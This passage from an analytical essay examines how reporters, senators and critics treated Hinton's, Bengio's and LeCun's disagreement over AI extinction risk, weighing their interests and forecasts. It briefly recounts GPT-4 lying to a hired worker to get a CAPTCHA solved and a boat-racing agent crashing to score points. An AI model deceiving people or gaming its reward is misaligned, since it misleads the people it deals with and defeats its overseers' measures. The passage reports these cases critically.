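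### The stories of June 2023 and the Munk debate

Reporters gave LeCun's dissent prominent coverage. The BBC reported his Paris remarks and introduced him as one of the three godfathers of AI, the same credential that had helped Hinton in May. Taylor reported the remarks alongside a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting, 42 percent of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The headline contrasted the executives with "one 'A.I. godfather'". Those polled included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, and running such companies does not qualify someone to predict the future of neural networks.

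Taylor reported several of LeCun's arguments, including the off switch and the turbojet, but gave none of Hinton's or Bengio's replies. She wrote instead that the two men had regrets about their life's work and that Bengio felt "lost", a word he later said he had never used. Readers could easily have concluded that LeCun was cheerful and the other two felt guilty, and missed that he disagreed with them about subgoals.

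The Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June was a better opportunity to hear the arguments. In this Canadian series, the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and complex systems, argued that it does not.

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that at the start 67 percent of the audience thought AI was an existential threat and 33 percent did not, and that 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system seems to have failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. They first announced a split of 61 to 39, then corrected it to 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points and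 a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

LeCun's side won under the debate's rules, but the vote is weak evidence that it persuaded the audience. Nobody has published how many people replied to the email, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. If 500 people replied, chance alone could have shifted the result by about 4 points either way. Nearly two thirds of the voters still agreed with Bengio. Few people changed their minds after more than an hour of debate with a Turing laureate on each side, although nearly all of them had said they were open to it.

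Von Wendt, who is convinced that the risk is serious and admits to being "heavily biased", had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He suspects that Mitchell helped LeCun by making him look moderate. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was coming and compared its chance of wiping us out to an asteroid's. Mitchell thought such machines were nowhere in sight and called the worry ungrounded speculation.

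Mitchell also complained to Griffiths about how reporters covered AI. She said the New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to them about why it needed help. When she looked into the story, she found that GPT-4 had no internet access, and that a person had suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in. She was right that these details made the story much less alarming, although by 2026 agents were doing worse things without such help.

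Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected this in the comments, writing that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands he had asked for at a workshop.

### The exchange of autumn 2023

The argument sharpened at the end of October, just before the Bletchley summit. Andrew Ng, who had compared fears of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. According to VentureBeat, he wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear for AI was that overhyped risks such as extinction would help lobbyists pass rules that suppress open-source software.

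Hinton replied on X, formerly Twitter, that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat was evidence against this conspiracy theory. LeCun told him that Hinton and Bengio were unintentionally helping people who wanted to close off AI research and protect their businesses. LeCun also argued for publishing models openly. Hinton sarcastically proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones.

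Hinton's example refutes the claim that companies invented the whole worry. It doesn't refute LeCun's complaint, because companies can exploit a sincere warning as easily as a false one. LeCun had answered Ng by praising Meta, his employer, for releasing its models and not lying about the risk. But he was more careful than Ng about motives. He added that he had not used the word "lying", and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. He thought a superiority complex made them trust themselves with AI and distrust everybody else.

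The week before, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio as a reminder that good friends can disagree about important things.

### How officials treated LeCun

LeCun appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after Bengio had testified to a Judiciary subcommittee. The chair, Mark Warner, introduced him as Meta's chief AI scientist and, "as I've learned, one of the real pioneers of machine learning". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, referred to LeCun's "Nobel Prize of computing".

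The senators showed no interest in LeCun's opinion about extinction. They asked about China, election fakes, watermarks and jobs, and nobody mentioned that he disagreed with Bengio. They mostly treated him as Meta's representative. Ron Wyden asked whether "your company" would support a bill on biased algorithms. When LeCun called for democratising access to AI, Warner said it sounded like the promises social media companies had made in the late 1990s, when they planned to add guardrails later. Warner later asked whether "vendors" alone should weigh the risks and benefits. LeCun replied that this was what regulations were for, and Warner pointed out that Congress had passed none for social media.

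LeCun said several questions about law were outside his expertise and offered to put senators in touch with someone at Meta. That was honest, but it can't have helped him look independent. The committee's only discussion of a machine pursuing the wrong goal came from Ding. He described a program that had to steer a boat round a course and learned that it could score more points by crashing. Warner said this was one step away from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

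Bengio got a warmer reception in July than LeCun got in September, although both had won the same prize. This suggests that senators cared about a scientist's employer as well as his awards. But the two committees had different jobs, and Warner had been fighting with Meta over election interference for years.

Other officials made more use of LeCun and his allies. The French government put him on the generative AI committee it formed that September. In December the organisers of a Senate forum on AI risk invited Ng as well as Bengio, and Ng told them that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (Ng, 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). Officials could easily hear from the sceptics, but the British and UN leaders who quoted the warnings in their speeches chose the other side, though Sunak did acknowledge that some experts thought the danger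 would never come.

### Critics who pointed to present harms

LeCun thought that Hinton and Bengio were too pessimistic about AI. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Meredith Whittaker objected to the warnings because they thought AI was already hurting people and that talk of extinction helped the companies responsible draw attention away from that harm.

All three had worked at Google. Whittaker, now president of Signal, helped organise a staff walkout in 2018 and left the following year. Gebru and Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) led the company's ethical AI team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and published in 2021, argued that large language models absorb the prejudices in their training text, use a lot of energy and mislead readers by sounding fluent. Google's managers objected to the paper, and Gebru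 left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, but the company says she resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

When the pause letter came out in March 2023, the four authors published a reply complaining that the letter's signatories were worried about imaginary digital minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power in a few hands. Whittaker told Fast Company in May that she was disappointed to hear from Hinton now, when he had not supported Gebru and others who took real risks much earlier in their careers.

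When CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton about this, Hinton said that their concerns were rather different from his and not as "existentially serious". He later told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, but that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings on the planet would be a greater threat. This fairly compares how bad the two outcomes would be, but it doesn't explain why he stayed silent in 2020, when he could have supported a colleague without ranking her concerns above his own.

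The complaint about Gebru and Mitchell bears on whether Hinton's and Bengio's standing made extinction risk credible. Gebru and Mitchell were insiders too, and losing their jobs in mid-career was a greater sacrifice than Hinton's retirement at 75. If an insider's personal sacrifice were enough to make officials listen, world leaders should have been quoting them in 2021. Their lack of a Turing Award may explain the difference, but they also spoke almost two years before ChatGPT, and about harms that sounded less dramatic. Some critics add that Gebru is a Black woman and that people take such warnings more seriously from older white men. This one comparison can't show which of these factors made the difference.

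Some people did pay attention to the earlier critics. Gebru's departure made headlines around the world, and thousands of Google employees and academics signed a protest. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time and of lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time. Companies changed their products in response. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt at length with biometric surveillance and discrimination.

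There is also little evidence that the extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign of this among the public, and societal harms got far more news coverage than existential risk did. Other senators at Bengio's hearing still asked about present harms, and in September 2024 the same subcommittee invited Margaret Mitchell and two former OpenAI insiders to a hearing on insiders' perspectives (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Some of what Bengio proposed, such as independent audits, would help with both present harms and extinction risk. The critics may still be right about a few crucial weeks or a few senior officials, whose attention is harder to measure.

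### What the laureates had to gain

Laypeople can also apply Goldman's tests to the three laureates by considering their interests, their track records and how many other experts agree with them. LeCun's interests counted against him in 2023. His employer, Meta, gave away the weights of its Llama models, and strict rules on powerful AI would have threatened that strategy. His reassurance about extinction suited Meta, so a listener could learn little from it.

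LeCun's doubts about language models, however, went against his employer's interest. Meta was spending heavily on its own models when he told Griffiths that language models would disappear within five years, so he probably believed what he said.

LeCun has since left Meta, which provides a rough test of whether his job had produced his opinions. If it had, they should have softened after he left. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Meta's influence therefore can't have been the main reason for his views.

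But LeCun has a new financial interest. He chairs AMI Labs, a company founded to build AI around world models, and said at a conference in July 2026 that he had left Meta to do this (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was raising $1 billion for the company while warning that the AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion". Investors have little reason to fund an alternative to language models unless they expect language models to fall short. LeCun has barely changed his remark about a dead end since 2023, when it went against his interest, but it now serves his interest.

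The interests of those who gave the warnings deserve the same scrutiny. Bengio now has a nonprofit that needs donations, and Hinton has little to gain except attention. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, thinks attention is a large part of the attraction. In an interview with Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he said that young people who resign from AI companies know they will be noticed, and that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. Jordan was talking about Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, not Hinton's from Google, but Hinton was also well off when he resigned. Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and thinks discussion of it does harm when it dominates.

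### What they had predicted

All three laureates have made poor forecasts. In November 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employed many of them. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than when he spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton knew a lot about image recognition and much less about hospitals, and his forecasts of how AI could overcome human society depend even more on things outside his field.

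Bengio made the opposite mistake in 2016 and 2019, when he expected progress to be slow. He deserves credit for openly admitting that he had changed his mind. In the summary of his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told senators that all three laureates had revised their estimates of when machines would match people's broad abilities.

LeCun's forecasts about language models have proved the least accurate. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions 14 months later. In June 2023 he told Griffiths that recent progress was "not particularly surprising" to researchers. That September, in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he acknowledged that people in the field, "including me", had been surprised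 by how well language models worked.

He also told the senators that these models could not plan or reason, and that systems with those abilities would probably come over the next decade. By November 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, public models could complete half of a set of difficult technical tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which AI agents had found in 88 hours. Doing either requires reasoning and planning in some useful sense.

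In his defence, LeCun can say that the systems of 2026 are not the chatbots he was describing, because companies now train them to work through long chains of reasoning and connect them to other software. He can also say that the five years he gave for language models to give way to something that could reason and plan do not end until June 2028. But the 2026 systems grew out of language models, which he still calls a dead end.

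LeCun has since made exceptions. In February 2026 he told an audience in India that language models mostly retrieve information, except in a few domains such as writing code and perhaps some mathematics (transcript in Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). That October in Seoul, he said AI replays what people already know, but again made exceptions for mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. These are large exceptions, because AI researchers do much of their work in mathematics and code, and Hinton and Bengio fear machines that could improve themselves.

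LeCun's view of learning from experience is better supported. He asked his Indian audience why a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours when no car can teach itself that quickly. He also expects progress to be gradual, and so far nothing has contradicted him on that. But a layperson comparing the three men's track records on the pace of AI since 2023 would trust Hinton and Bengio more. Those records aren't direct evidence about extinction, because none of their views on it has been tested.

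### What two laureates out of three are worth

Two of the three 2018 laureates are worried and one is not, which sounds like a clear majority. Suppose each of them would be right about a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time, and that they reached their opinions independently. If p is that chance, the likelihood ratio for a two-to-one split is

p² × (1 − p) / [(1 − p)² × p] = p / (1 − p) = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3.

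If Hinton and Bengio had reached their views independently, LeCun's denial would cancel one of their warnings and leave the same ratio as a warning from a single laureate. If Bengio had simply followed Hinton, the two would count as one witness, LeCun would cancel that witness, and the ratio would be 1. Hinton and Bengio were partly independent, so their two warnings against LeCun's one denial are worth something between one witness and none. The earlier worked example favored the warners more because it treated a denial as weaker evidence than a warning.

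Combining the three laureates' probabilities is as awkward as counting their views as yes-or-no votes. Suppose Hinton and Bengio both put the chance of extinction at 15 percent, and LeCun put it at about one in 100 million, Tegmark's estimate of the asteroid risk LeCun had mentioned. The ordinary average is then 10 percent, mostly reflecting Hinton's and Bengio's concern. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the cube root of the three figures multiplied together, which is only about 0.06 percent because LeCun's extreme confidence outweighs the other two estimates.

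In the autumn of 2023, Hinton objected to that confidence, writing that if LeCun thought the risk of a takeover was minuscule, he must be giving a lot of weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of equally qualified experts. The objection is a good one against anyone who claims near certainty when their peers disagree. By the same reasoning, Hinton should move some way towards LeCun, and he seems to have done so. He has said that his own estimate of the danger was higher than the figures he gives, and that he lowered them out of respect for people who disagree.

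The support of other Turing laureates doesn't settle the matter. Andrew Yao, who won in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation, joined Hinton and Bengio in the October 2023 proposal on safety spending. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who had campaigned for decades about nuclear war, signed the CAIS statement. Neither had made a career of building neural networks, so their support is mainly evidence that a careful outsider can find the argument convincing.

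Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who won the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, are closer to the subject. When they received it, Barto criticised companies for releasing software to millions of people without proper safeguards, but he was talking about engineering practice, not extinction. Sutton expects machines to succeed us and thinks we should accept it. He agrees with Hinton that people may lose control but disagrees that this would be a disaster, so he doesn't fit on either side. More than 75 people have won the award, and most of them have taken no well-known position. A count of the laureates who have spoken up therefore includes only those who felt strongly enough to do so.

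### False balance or false consensus

Reporters can misrepresent a scientific dispute by giving a few dissenters as much space as nearly everyone else in the field, or by writing as though the experts agreed when they don't. Media scholars call the first error false balance, and newspapers long made it when covering climate change.

Stories could reasonably set one laureate against another in an even debate about whether to worry, since at least two fifths of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Treating LeCun as a crank would have been worse. If anything, his remark that the idea was "preposterously ridiculous" is further from the typical researcher's view than Hinton's estimate is.

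The other mistake, treating AI experts as united, was more common in the spring. Columnists wrote that a critical mass of them saw an existential threat. The CAIS statement listed only people who agreed with it, as any petition does, and officials later quoted it as the judgement of hundreds of experts. Someone who followed the news only on 30 May could have thought the whole field agreed. LeCun had made that hard to believe by mid-June, so the impression soon faded in the press but lasted longer in political speeches. Nobody has counted how often stories about the warnings also quoted a sceptic, and a count might change this assessment.

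Pairing the godfathers also left out people whose views fit neither side. Gebru's complaint that AI was already doing harm could be true whether Hinton or LeCun was right. The typical researcher, who thought extinction unlikely but wanted more work on safety, rarely made headlines either. Readers would have learned more about the field from the 2022 survey's publicly available median of 5 percent than from another quotation from a godfather.
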